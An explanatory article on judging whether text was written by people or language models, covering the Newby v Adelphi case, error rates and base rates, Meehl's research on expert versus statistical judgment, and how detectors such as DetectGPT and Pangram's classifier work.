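# Human experts and statistical detectors in identifying AI-generated text

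## What is being judged, and how a judgment is scored

Detecting AI-generated text means judging whether a person or a language model wrote a text. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting how a text is likely to continue. Some people judge by reading the text. Others run it through a detector, a program that assigns a score or label by a fixed procedure. Universities and publishers now act on both kinds of judgment, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on either.

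In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay. His lecturer, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. The detector Turnitin had scored the essay at 100%, the highest rating Oelze had ever seen, though he wrote that he did not take the score alone as conclusive proof. According to court papers reported by Newsday, he also thought the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student, lacked required details, drew on works he had not assigned, used phrases like "apostolic journeys" and did not sound like Newby. Newby, who has autism and a language processing disorder, denied using AI and said he had worked on the essay with tutors. His parents ran it through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

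The university upheld the charge and sent him to a plagiarism workshop; a second offence could have led to expulsion. He sued, and the judge annulled the finding (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). A later email from Oelze had undercut the charge, and the university had denied Newby an adviser, ignored the two 0% results and let the official who ruled against him also decide his appeal. The court did not decide who wrote the essay. One reader and three programs had judged it, and they split two against two. How accurate are human readers and detection programs, and would they be more accurate together?

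### Words and ideas

Scoring a verdict requires a fact to compare it with, and "written by AI" can refer to several different facts. In AI-generated text, a language model produced the wording from a prompt. In AI-edited text, a person wrote the wording and a language model polished or rewrote it. Researchers often blur the two. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) compares published definitions and finds no agreement. Crothers and colleagues (2023) count any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes a student's own essay after a program has corrected the commas. Other definitions refer only to text that a model generated and don't specify whether corrections count.

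A second distinction cuts across the first. In August 2026 the detector Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he replied, and the paper's opinion editor defended him on the ground that the argument was his own. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, use the episode to separate a text's ideas, meaning what its author decided to say (the claims, the events, the order), from its prose, the words that say it. A person or a model can supply either, which gives the four combinations that Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, used to test detectors:

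| | A person wrote the prose | A model wrote the prose |
|---|---|---|
| **A person had the ideas** | Fully human: a student plans and writes an essay alone | Human ideas, AI prose: a model polishes a researcher's draft, or writes an op-ed from the author's detailed plan |
| **A model had the ideas** | AI ideas, human prose: a student asks a chatbot for an outline and writes from it | Fully AI: a chatbot writes an essay from a one-line prompt |

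The top right cell is awkward because it holds both AI-edited text and AI-generated text in which a person did much of the thinking, and the amount of that thinking can vary widely. Rajendhran and colleagues imitated this variation with a series of prompts, ranging from a bare topic to a complete outline that the model had to follow without adding anything.

### Why edited text has no single answer

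Even watching an essay being written from start to finish would not settle whether to label it human or AI-generated. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) had 99 people write in an editor that logged every change and every request to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the 362 texts they kept, the models supplied 51% of the words on average, and the text switched between human and AI passages about 23 times.

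Anyone can use that log to work out who wrote each word, but to label the whole text as AI or human they must also choose a rule. One simple rule calls a text AI if the share of AI words reaches some cut-off. If a model wrote 180 words of a 450-word essay, the share is 40%, so the essay is an AI text with a cut-off of 10% and a human one with a cut-off of 50%. Other rules count an AI sentence against the writer only if the writer asked for more than language polishing, or only if the sentence carries a key idea. Each of these rules is a sensible reading of some university policy.

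The choice of cut-off has a large effect on a detector's measured performance. Dycke and colleagues used the same detector and texts and varied only the cut-off, between 10% and 50%. The detector's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when it misses AI texts or flags human ones, shifted by 0.07 on their own collection and by as much as 0.8 on another.

Detector makers and test builders also disagree on how much machine editing makes a human text count as AI prose. One of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used counts it as AI prose after the lightest machine edit, which changes a median of 2% of the words, while Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. According to the technology site The Decoder, Pangram's makers conceded that the boundaries between categories in an earlier version were "more of an art than a science".

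It is even harder to tell from a text who did the thinking. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers. One lets a model construct an argument and accepts it without checking. The other develops the same argument in a long and critical dialogue with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and receive identical wording. No detector, however fine its categories, can distinguish the two cases from the final text alone. This rules out certainty, but a judge can still make good guesses. If most texts with a certain kind of outline come from models, a judge who attributes such texts to models will usually be right.

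These problems all apply to Newby's essay. Oelze said that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing aid, but Newby said he had mentioned only his tutors. If a program corrected his grammar, the essay was AI-edited, and its label depends on the cut-off. If his tutors reworked it with him line by line, a verdict of "human" would be correct but would not show that all the wording was his.

### The judges

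An ordinary reader has no special experience of AI writing. A professional reader, such as Oelze, judges writing for a living, for example as a teacher, editor, linguist or reviewer. A practised reader often uses language models for writing and so knows what their prose is like. The last two groups overlap, since many teachers use chatbots every day, but marking essays and prompting models are different kinds of experience, and the "experts" in a study may have either.

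Detectors vary as well. Turnitin and Pangram sell specialized detection programs. One can also ask a general-purpose chatbot, as the literary magazine *Granta* did in May 2026, when it asked Claude whether AI had written a story that went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. People mocked the magazine for this. Desai and colleagues, who gave 72 such models one fixed prompt, think *Granta* was only a few months too early in asking a chatbot.

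### Rates and thresholds

All these judges can mistake a human text for AI or an AI text for human. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a judge wrongly flags as AI. The true positive rate is the share of AI-generated texts that the judge flags, and the false negative rate is the share that it misses. A false positive rate of 5% means that the judge flags 5% of the human texts, not that 5% of its flags are wrong.

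Most detectors give each text a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) write s for the score and τ for the threshold. The false positive rate is the probability that s ≥ τ when a person wrote the text, and the false negative rate is the probability that s < τ when a model did. Raising τ flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. Human readers also have thresholds, though they seldom write them down. A marker who flags a text as AI-generated only when nearly certain is using a high threshold.

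In an invented example, a detector scores four AI texts at 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, and four human texts at 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.70 catches three of the AI texts and flags no human texts. A threshold of 0.35 catches all four AI texts but also flags one human text. A common method picks the threshold with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. This method doesn't favor either threshold here, because the gap is 75 percentage points at both (75 minus 0, and 100 minus 25). The choice would still matter to a student who wrote the text scored 0.60, because only the lower threshold would wrongly flag it.

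AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The eight scores make 16 pairs of one AI text and one human text, and the AI text scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but much less useful to a marker, who has to act at one particular threshold.

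The meaning of a raw score also depends on the type of text. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram in August 2025 on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, with matching passages from GPT-4.1, two Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0000 for excerpts from novels. At those thresholds, a score of 0.5 would have been classified as AI-generated for a restaurant review but as human for an excerpt from a novel.

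A more cautious method is to choose an acceptable false positive rate first, then set the threshold to meet it. Rajendhran and colleagues did this with IdeaLens, their detector of AI-generated ideas. They allowed it to flag 1% of a large set of human documents, which put the threshold at 86.3%. Druckenmiller's op-ed scored 98.3%, so IdeaLens flagged its ideas as AI-generated, as Pangram had flagged its prose. Rajendhran and colleagues add that this result is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote the op-ed.

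### A thousand essays

How many accusations are correct depends not only on the true and false positive rates but also on the base rate, the share of AI-generated texts among all the texts being judged. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays. Judge A has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so A flags 90 of the AI essays and 45 of the 900 human ones. A third of A's accusations are therefore against innocent students. Judge B also catches 90% of the AI essays but has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so B makes 90 correct accusations and about one false one.

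The ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a flag counts as evidence. It is 18 for A and 900 for B. The two differ much less in overall accuracy. A gets 94.5% of the essays right and B 98.9%, while a judge who never flags an essay gets 90%.

The same two judges look very different when the base rate changes:

| AI essays among 1,000 | Judge A: correct and false accusations | A's accusations that are right | Judge B: correct and false accusations | B's accusations that are right |
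|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and about 50 | 15% | 9 and about 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 and 45 | 67% | 90 and about 1 | 99% |
| 500 | 450 and 25 | 95% | 450 and about 0.5 | 99.9% |

Turnitin puts its own false positive rate at about 1%, according to Newsday. Among 900 human essays that would be nine students.

In practice, markers don't know the base rate, the share of texts that AI wrote, and it varies widely. Pangram 4.1 flagged 770 (49%) of the 1,559 peer reviews that Desai and colleagues gathered from 47 journals in autumn 2026. The share flagged can differ from the base rate, though. Judge A flags 13.5% of the essays when AI wrote 10% of them.

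### Confidence, and records without errors

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. It is separate from accuracy:

- One reader is right about 95 essays in 100 and says "70% sure" every time: accurate, and badly calibrated.
- Another is right about 60 in 100 and says "60% sure" every time: much less accurate, and perfectly calibrated.

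The second reader's opinion is still useful to a committee, because the committee knows how little weight to give it. Detector scores need the same check. A score of 98% means a 98% chance that a text is AI-generated only if about 98 in 100 texts with that score are AI-generated.

A judge whose true error rate is above zero can easily have a spotless record. Many markers will say that they have never accused anyone wrongly, and some detectors complete a test without a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags a share p of human texts, the chance of judging n of them without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a clean run of n human texts is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with any false positive rate up to about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of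 three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

A marker who flags none of 60 essays known to be human-written may therefore still have a false positive rate as high as 5%, the same as Judge A's. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 human-written essays. Few people have been tested on that many, but programs can be. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human documents Desai and colleagues used to measure false positives, which puts the upper limit on its rate at about 0.03%, or one in 3,200.

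The cap holds only for texts like those in the test. Desai and colleagues excluded texts that weren't in English because they suspected machine translation. Such a collection may also contain little or no writing by students with disabilities who go over each sentence with a tutor. Finding no false positives in other people's writing puts no limit on how often a detector flags theirs.

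## Expert judgment and statistical rules since 1954

Micah Oelze had a Turnitin score and a list of his own impressions, and he weighed them in his head. Psychologists call this clinical judgment, and since the 1920s they have compared it with following a fixed rule. The name comes from the psychiatrists and psychologists in the early studies, but it applies equally to loan officers and to teachers reading essays.

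Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the terms of the debate in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinical judge thinks over the facts of a case, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. A statistical judge puts the facts into an equation, a table or a simple count derived from past cases, and anyone who puts in the same facts gets the same answer. The two terms refer only to "ways of combining data (not to its source)", as Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (1993), which extended their 1989 article in *Science*.

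A psychiatrist's hunch that a patient is withdrawn can therefore be used in a statistical judgment, if someone scores it from 1 to 5 and enters it in a formula. A doctor who weighs a blood test against how the patient looks is making a clinical judgment. Oelze's verdict was also clinical, even though a program supplied part of his evidence. A marker who gave each essay one point per stock phrase, and reported every essay above a cut-off calculated from old essays, would be judging statistically even when working by hand.

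In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) count any procedure with exactly reproducible output as mechanical, including computer programs. A detector with a fixed threshold qualifies. A chatbot is a less clear case because its answer can change with the wording of the question or from one run to the next. A fixed prompt, like the one Desai and colleagues gave their 72 models, removes only the variation due to wording.

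### Seventy years of comparisons

The oldest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners paroled from Illinois prisons. For each one, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, were favourable or unfavourable to success on parole. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions, and Meehl gave the results for two of them. When they predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also left some cases undecided, while the count covered everybody.

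In a study that Theodore Sarbin published in 1943, college counsellors forecast the first-term grades of 162 new students at Minnesota. They had an interview with each student, personality and interest tests, and an eight-page form about hobbies, siblings and the books at home. An equation made the same forecasts from two numbers that the counsellors also had, school rank and an aptitude score. Its forecasts correlated 0.70 with the women's grades and 0.45 with the men's, compared with 0.69 and 0.35 for the counsellors' forecasts.

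Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies by 1954. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better, and the exception rested on a statistical error and should have counted as a tie. But in passages excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl pointed out that nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a psychosis. He also complained that the studies included too little information about the clinicians' skill. Perhaps a few clinicians could consistently beat the rule, but only a long follow-up would distinguish a good judge from the "momentarily luckiest fellow" in the group.

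The later studies covered many more subjects. Dawes and colleagues list ten, including heart attacks, bankruptcy, police dismissals and success in graduate school. In one study, loan officers looked at the accounts of 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical method.

The standard summary is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues. It pools the results of 136 studies of health and human behavior in which people and a mechanical procedure predicted the same thing. The mechanical procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

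In their own tally of the same 136 studies, Grove and Meehl counted 64 for the rule, 64 ties and 8 for the clinicians. They called a study a tie if the gap in accuracy was smaller than the gap between 50% and 60% correct. On their scale, that equals the gap between 90% and about 95%, which would halve the number of mistakes, so a small advantage can matter a great deal when both judges are already good.

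The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians usually had. They also thought it fair to count ties in the rule's favor because rules are cheaper. That argument is weaker for essays, since a teacher has to read them anyway.

A second meta-analysis, published in 2006, covered only mental health practitioners. It drew 92 comparisons from 67 studies spanning 56 years and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate overall. They were 13% more accurate in the 48 comparisons that met the strictest standards. The advantage varied with the kind of prediction, the kind of formula and how much information the clinicians had.

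A statistical rule could beat the experts and still predict poorly. In Pennsylvania, parole interviewers rated over a thousand prisoners on their risk of future crime and other dangers. Their ratings predicted almost nothing about the following year (the highest correlation was 0.06). A formula based on three facts did better, with a correlation of 0.22, but that explains only about 5% of the variation in outcomes.

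### Why the rule usually wins

Part of the answer is that people are inconsistent. A marker who reads the same essay in September and December may flag it only once, while a formula will give it the same score both times.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, he then fitted an equation to predict the clinician's verdicts, not the correct diagnoses, which he left out of the fitting. On new cases, the equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

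This sounds impossible, but the arithmetic is simple. Split a judge's ratings into the part that a linear formula reproduces and a leftover part. If the leftover has no connection with the truth, then

judge's accuracy = formula's accuracy × R

where accuracy means correlation with the truth and R is the correlation between the formula's output and the judge's ratings. Say R is 0.8 and the formula correlates 0.50 with the truth. The judge then gets 0.40. Nobody's R is exactly 1, so the copy comes out ahead of the original every time, as long as the leftover is worthless.

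The argument could fail because that condition may not hold. The leftover includes fatigue and mood, but also anything the judge has noticed that a weighted sum can't express, such as one cue mattering only when another is present. Experts tend to think their skill lies in noticing such things. According to Dawes and colleagues, studies that separate the linear part from the leftover consistently find that only the linear part is related to the outcome. Faust (1989) adds in *Data integration in legal evaluations* that people often struggle to see patterns among just two or three variables, and that more data doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

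People also weight cues badly. Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that rules with crude weights do surprisingly well. It is often enough to know which cues matter and in which direction, put them on the same scale and add them up. When the cues tend to go together, most sensible weightings rank the cases in nearly the same order. Crude weights are also not estimated from a small sample, so they cannot reflect its chance patterns. In Grove and Meehl's collection, however, equations with properly fitted weights did best and plain sums did less well.

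Dawes tested this on an admissions committee at the University of Oregon, where he taught. The committee had chosen graduate students by reading whole files, but grade-point average alone predicted the students' success better than the committee did. A formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected without screening out anyone the committee accepted. Dawes announced that he would use such a screen the next year, then secretly passed along any applicants below the cutoff who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues never noticed, and they rated none of these applicants high enough to have a chance of admission.

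The clinicians were often good at seeing the evidence, however. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated tissue slides on nine features and on overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the same pathologists' nine ratings did. An older study of electroshock treatment used 30 ratings of patients with schizophrenia, some of them as vague as "anal-erotic" character. Adding the ratings with rough weights predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, against 45% for the psychiatric staff, even though the staff had probably influenced the records of how the patients turned out. Text detection may likewise be a task in which a reader should spot the odd phrases and a formula should combine them.

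Experts also seldom find out how their cases turned out, and what they do learn is one-sided. The Pennsylvania board granted parole in 84.7% of its decisions, and it could never learn how the prisoners it refused would have behaved if released. Without such knowledge, experts can't correct the weight they give to each piece of evidence. Grove and Meehl found that years of training and experience made little or no difference to how well clinicians did compared with the rule.

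Feedback doesn't always help, either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would do in combat. The officer school then sent back statistics showing that the assessments were nearly worthless, but he was just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

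### Broken legs

Meehl gave the best-known exception. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, a forecaster who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the equation. Almost nobody goes to the cinema on the day they break a leg, and the equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare.

A counterpart for text would be a newspaper column that a detector flags as AI-generated and a librarian then finds in a printed issue from 1987. The print date would show that the flag was wrong, whatever the detector's error rate.

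People often see exceptions to a statistical rule where there are none. Goldberg gave clinicians a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, which was right about 70% of the time. When they were allowed to depart from it, they did worse than the rule. Hal Arkes, Dawes and a colleague repeated the experiment with baseball. They told people that, when choosing between two candidates for Most Valuable Player, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew less both averaged fewer, and the more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. Dawes and colleagues warn that researchers have tried this in only a few settings.

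So a good reason for overruling a formula should be a fact that is close to decisive by itself, that the formula missed, and that someone else can check. "He broke his leg" meets this standard, while "This doesn't sound like him" is the vaguer sort of impression that the clinicians in these studies kept relying on.

### When intuition earns trust

Many experts have remarkable intuition, and Gary Klein spent his career studying them. Fire commanders usually consider only one plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if they see no problem. Chess masters recognise about 50,000 to 100,000 patterns after a decade of serious play. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. By questioning the nurses about particular cases, researchers identified a set of signs, a few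 of which were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Kahneman had spent his career documenting how badly experts judge. He and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, but they mostly agreed. They settled on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict the outcome, and the judge must have had a chance to learn those regularities through practice with feedback. The judge's confidence is not a reliable guide. Chess meets both conditions, while predicting how a stranger will behave a year after leaving prison meets neither very well.

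Most of the studies in Meehl's tally come from fields where much is unpredictable for everyone and feedback is scarce, so they are a fair guide to the judgment of parole boards but perhaps not to that of firefighters. It is an empirical question whether readers trying to identify AI-generated essays are more like parole boards or firefighters. Unlike parole boards, these readers are judging something that has already happened, so later events cannot make their judgments wrong. If the wording carries enough traces of its origin, a reader who has learned to recognize them might do very well.

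Medical studies also give the critics some support. A review of the few studies comparing doctors with rules for diagnosing disease found that the rules were rarely better. Usually, either the doctors or the rule correctly cleared more healthy patients but missed more sick ones. The reviewers thought this was mainly because the doctors and the rules used different thresholds. In intensive care, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted survival better than the scoring system APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues reply that the specialist had information the formula didn't include, and that a later version, APACHE-III, beat the doctors. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim for rules hard to refute, because any rule's failure can be blamed on missing information. It also doesn't help people who have to make decisions while the old version is still in use.

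In his notebook page *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, updated as recently as 2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi tries to reconcile Meehl's findings with research on "fast and frugal" heuristics, which seems to show that people judge very well with simple shortcuts under natural conditions. He suggests that the comparisons with clinicians may have been artificial, that the shortcuts may fail in consulting rooms, or that clinical judgment may itself be a shortcut, about as good as a brain can manage in the time. If it is a shortcut, it is hard to explain why clinicians in some fields do keep pace with the equations. He says he can't decide among the three explanations.

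### The argument applied to text

Carried over to AI-generated text, the case for preferring a detector to a reader goes like this:

1. The reader and the rule work from the same text.
2. Someone has validated the rule on cases like this one.
3. The link between the cues and authorship is stable.
4. Expert readers seldom find out whether they were right.

Therefore, where the reader and the rule disagree, prefer the rule.

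The conclusion is only that statistical rules are preferable to expert judgment. The Pennsylvania formula was preferable to the interviewers but still nearly useless. The argument also assumes that there is only one rule. Newby's essay had three detector results, one at 100% and two at 0%, and a person who picks among them by feel is using clinical judgment again. A statistical approach would fix in advance which detector to use, or a formula for combining their results.

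Markers may know things that aren't in the text, such as how the student usually writes, but this alone doesn't refute the first premise. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies the clinicians had extra information, and in 128 of the 136 studies they still didn't clearly outperform the statistical rules. A successful objection needs a fact like the broken leg. Some of the best candidates, such as drafts or the 1987 newspaper, lie outside the text, but others are in it. If a student has pasted in the chatbot's offer to make the essay longer, any reader will see what happened, while a detector that scores the overall wording may give that sentence little weight.

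The second premise comes from one of Meehl's rules for a fair comparison, that researchers must test an equation on cases they didn't use to build it. Requiring tests on "cases like this one" is stricter, and it is easy to fall short. Jabarian and Imas found that the best threshold for restaurant reviews was hundreds of times lower than the one for excerpts from novels, so a detector tested on one kind of text may do badly on another. A high error rate on texts like the one at issue would defeat the premise, and so would the lack of any measurement. A lack of measurement leaves the detector without support, but it favors the reader only if someone has tested the reader on such texts.

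The third premise was easy to satisfy in Meehl's day. School rank kept predicting college grades from one class to the next, so Sarbin could apply an equation from one year's students to another's. Language models change every few months, their users can ask for a different style, and people may pick up the models' phrases. If the cues shift quickly enough, a rule fitted to last year's models can fail without warning. But an unstable link between cues and authorship also violates Kahneman and Klein's first condition, because readers can't learn regularities that don't last. To use this premise against statistical detectors, a critic has to show that readers adapt faster than developers can refit the detectors.

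Lecturers mostly fit the fourth premise. When they suspect that an essay is AI-generated, the student denies it or confesses, and often nobody establishes who wrote it. The accusation may also affect the outcome. The psychologist Robin Hogarth tells of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for sensing which patients were about to come down with typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand without washing between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. Similarly, a marker who takes every university penalty as proof of their ability to spot AI text may be counting penalties that their own accusations helped bring about.

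Practised readers may be an exception. Someone who uses a chatbot for writing every day sees thousands of passages and knows where each came from, without waiting for a hearing. This teaches them what models write, but much less about which human writers sound the same, which they need to know to avoid false accusations. Deliberate training, in which readers judge known human and AI texts and get the answer after each guess, could teach both.

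## How a detector turns a text into a score

Few lecturers get training like that, but a program can be trained that way on millions of texts, as Pangram's detectors were. Older detectors instead measured how predictable a text is to a language model. More recently, people have begun asking a chatbot whether a text is AI-generated. Watermarking, in which a company hides a statistical pattern in its model's wording, needs that company's cooperation, so it can't show where an arbitrary text came from.

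### Predictability

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To do this for a text the model didn't write, a program feeds the text in and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually appears. Multiplying these probabilities gives the model's probability for the whole text (Jawahar, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2020, *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text*).

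Longer texts have smaller products, so detectors use a kind of average called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "After lunch she went" and continues "back to the office", and a model gives those last four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. The product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the sentence ended with "quarry" instead of "office", and the model gave "quarry" a probability of 1/4,096, the perplexity would be 16. One odd word makes a big difference to a short passage, but in a text of 500 tokens the same swap would raise the perplexity by about 1%.

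Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because the model mostly picks probable tokens. The simplest detector therefore computes a text's perplexity and flags the text if the value is below a threshold. The first version of GPTZero, a commercial detector, also measured "burstiness", or how much perplexity varies within a text. Developers often enforce the choice of probable tokens with top-k sampling, which limits the model to the k most likely tokens at each step. Jawahar and colleagues report that the resulting text contains too many common words, and that detectors pick up the excess.

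Human writing can also be predictable. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, note that perplexity detectors fail on the Declaration of Independence. Its text appears many times in language models' training data, so the models assign high probabilities to its words. A 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues found that detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-native speakers of English, and Emi and Spero suggest simple language as one reason.

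Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, looked for something more specific than low perplexity. If a model wrote a passage, its wording should be close to the best the model could find, so small changes should nearly always make the passage less probable. A human writer doesn't aim at the model's favorite wording, so changes to a human passage may raise or lower its probability. Their method tests for this:

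1. Blank out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, and let another language model fill the gaps. Repeat to get about 100 slightly different versions.
2. Use the suspected model to compute the log probability of the original and of every version.
3. Subtract the versions' average from the original's figure, and divide by the standard deviation of the versions' figures. Flag the text if the result exceeds a threshold.

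In an invented example, an AI passage has a log probability of −200 and a plainly written human passage of the same length has −205, so their perplexities are almost the same. Rewrites of the AI passage average −215, and rewrites of the human passage average −206. The drops of 15 and 1 make the two passages easy to tell apart.

On news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a model from 2022, the method reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this type. On stories it did little better than the earlier methods. It works best with probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which OpenAI did not provide for ChatGPT. Another model's probabilities can be used instead, but the results are less accurate. The method still mistakes the Declaration of Independence for AI-generated text, because almost any change to a sentence that a model has memorized makes it less probable,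 just as with a sentence the model wrote.

Two later methods also rely on probabilities. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) is a more efficient variant of DetectGPT. Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues published in 2024, uses two language models. It compares the text's perplexity with the models' cross-perplexity, a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. Neither method requires training a detector on labelled examples.

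### Learning from pairs

A trained classifier is a neural network that turns a text into a number. Its developers give it texts labeled as human or AI-written and adjust its internal weights until its numbers match the labels. It is a statistical method in Meehl's sense, a fixed rule derived from past cases, but unlike Sarbin's equation for college grades, it has no short list of cues that someone could cite at a hearing.

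What a classifier learns depends on its training examples. If all the human texts were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were essays, it could get every example right by learning to recognize reviews. Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram, therefore gave each human text a "mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a review, they asked a model for a new review of the same business with the same star rating. For an essay, they first asked for a title that would fit it, then for an essay with that title. Sometimes they also had the model continue from the human text's opening sentences, to make the mirror closer in style. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because the classifier would otherwise have learned to look for little else.

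The developers had about 28 million human texts, all from 2021 or earlier, but training on more data soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples of each kind of text and stayed below 98% even with a million examples in all. They thought most examples were too easy, so the classifier learned nothing more from them once it could get them right.

They solved this with hard-negative mining, which concentrates on the classifier's own mistakes:

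1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 texts, half of them mirrors.
2. Run it over the pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags as AI, up to 10,000 of each kind.
3. Generate a mirror for each of these, add both to the training set and retrain.
4. Repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The false positive rate on human texts kept out of training fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. On emails, a category with no examples in the training data, it fell from 6.60% to zero. This suggests the classifier had learned something more general than the quirks of the texts it had misclassified.

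In each round of training, the classifier received a sample of the human texts it had wrongly flagged, labeled as human, along with a machine-written version of each for comparison. Parole boards and lecturers seldom get this kind of feedback. The human texts all predate ChatGPT, which makes their labels trustworthy, but they can't reflect how people write now that many read chatbot prose daily. The pool had 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for Emi and Spero to mine for false positives.

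Emi, Spero and Masrour (2025), in *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3*, later extended the idea to AI texts mistaken for human ones. They searched a public collection for the AI texts their classifier had misjudged most badly and added them to the training data with their human counterparts.

By 2026, Pangram's score indicated the degree of AI use in a text. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) defines a score up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more as AI. The program divides long documents into segments. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes the version released in July 2026 as better at detecting small edits and the places where a text switches between a person's wording and a model's.

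Pangram's detector changes as the company improves it. Five days after releasing version 3.3, the company fixed a bug and warned users that up to 3% of predictions might change. Anyone trying to reproduce a Pangram result from a disciplinary file therefore needs to know the exact version as well as the score.

### Asking a chatbot

In 2023 a Texas A&M professor gave several students zeros because ChatGPT had claimed to have written their papers. The blogger n8programs recounts the episode in *AI Has an Eye for AI* and explains that the claim was worthless because a chatbot has no memory of the texts it has produced for other people. It can only judge by style, as a human reader would.

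n8programs asked a series of language models to classify 50 human and 50 AI passages, allowing only a one-word answer. GPT-4, from 2023, got 52% right, about what guessing would achieve, while the leading models of early 2026 got more than 90%. But GPT-4's accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt included four labelled examples of each kind. n8programs concludes that the older models had mainly lacked exposure to AI-generated text. Pangram paid for the test, and its chief executive suggested the idea.

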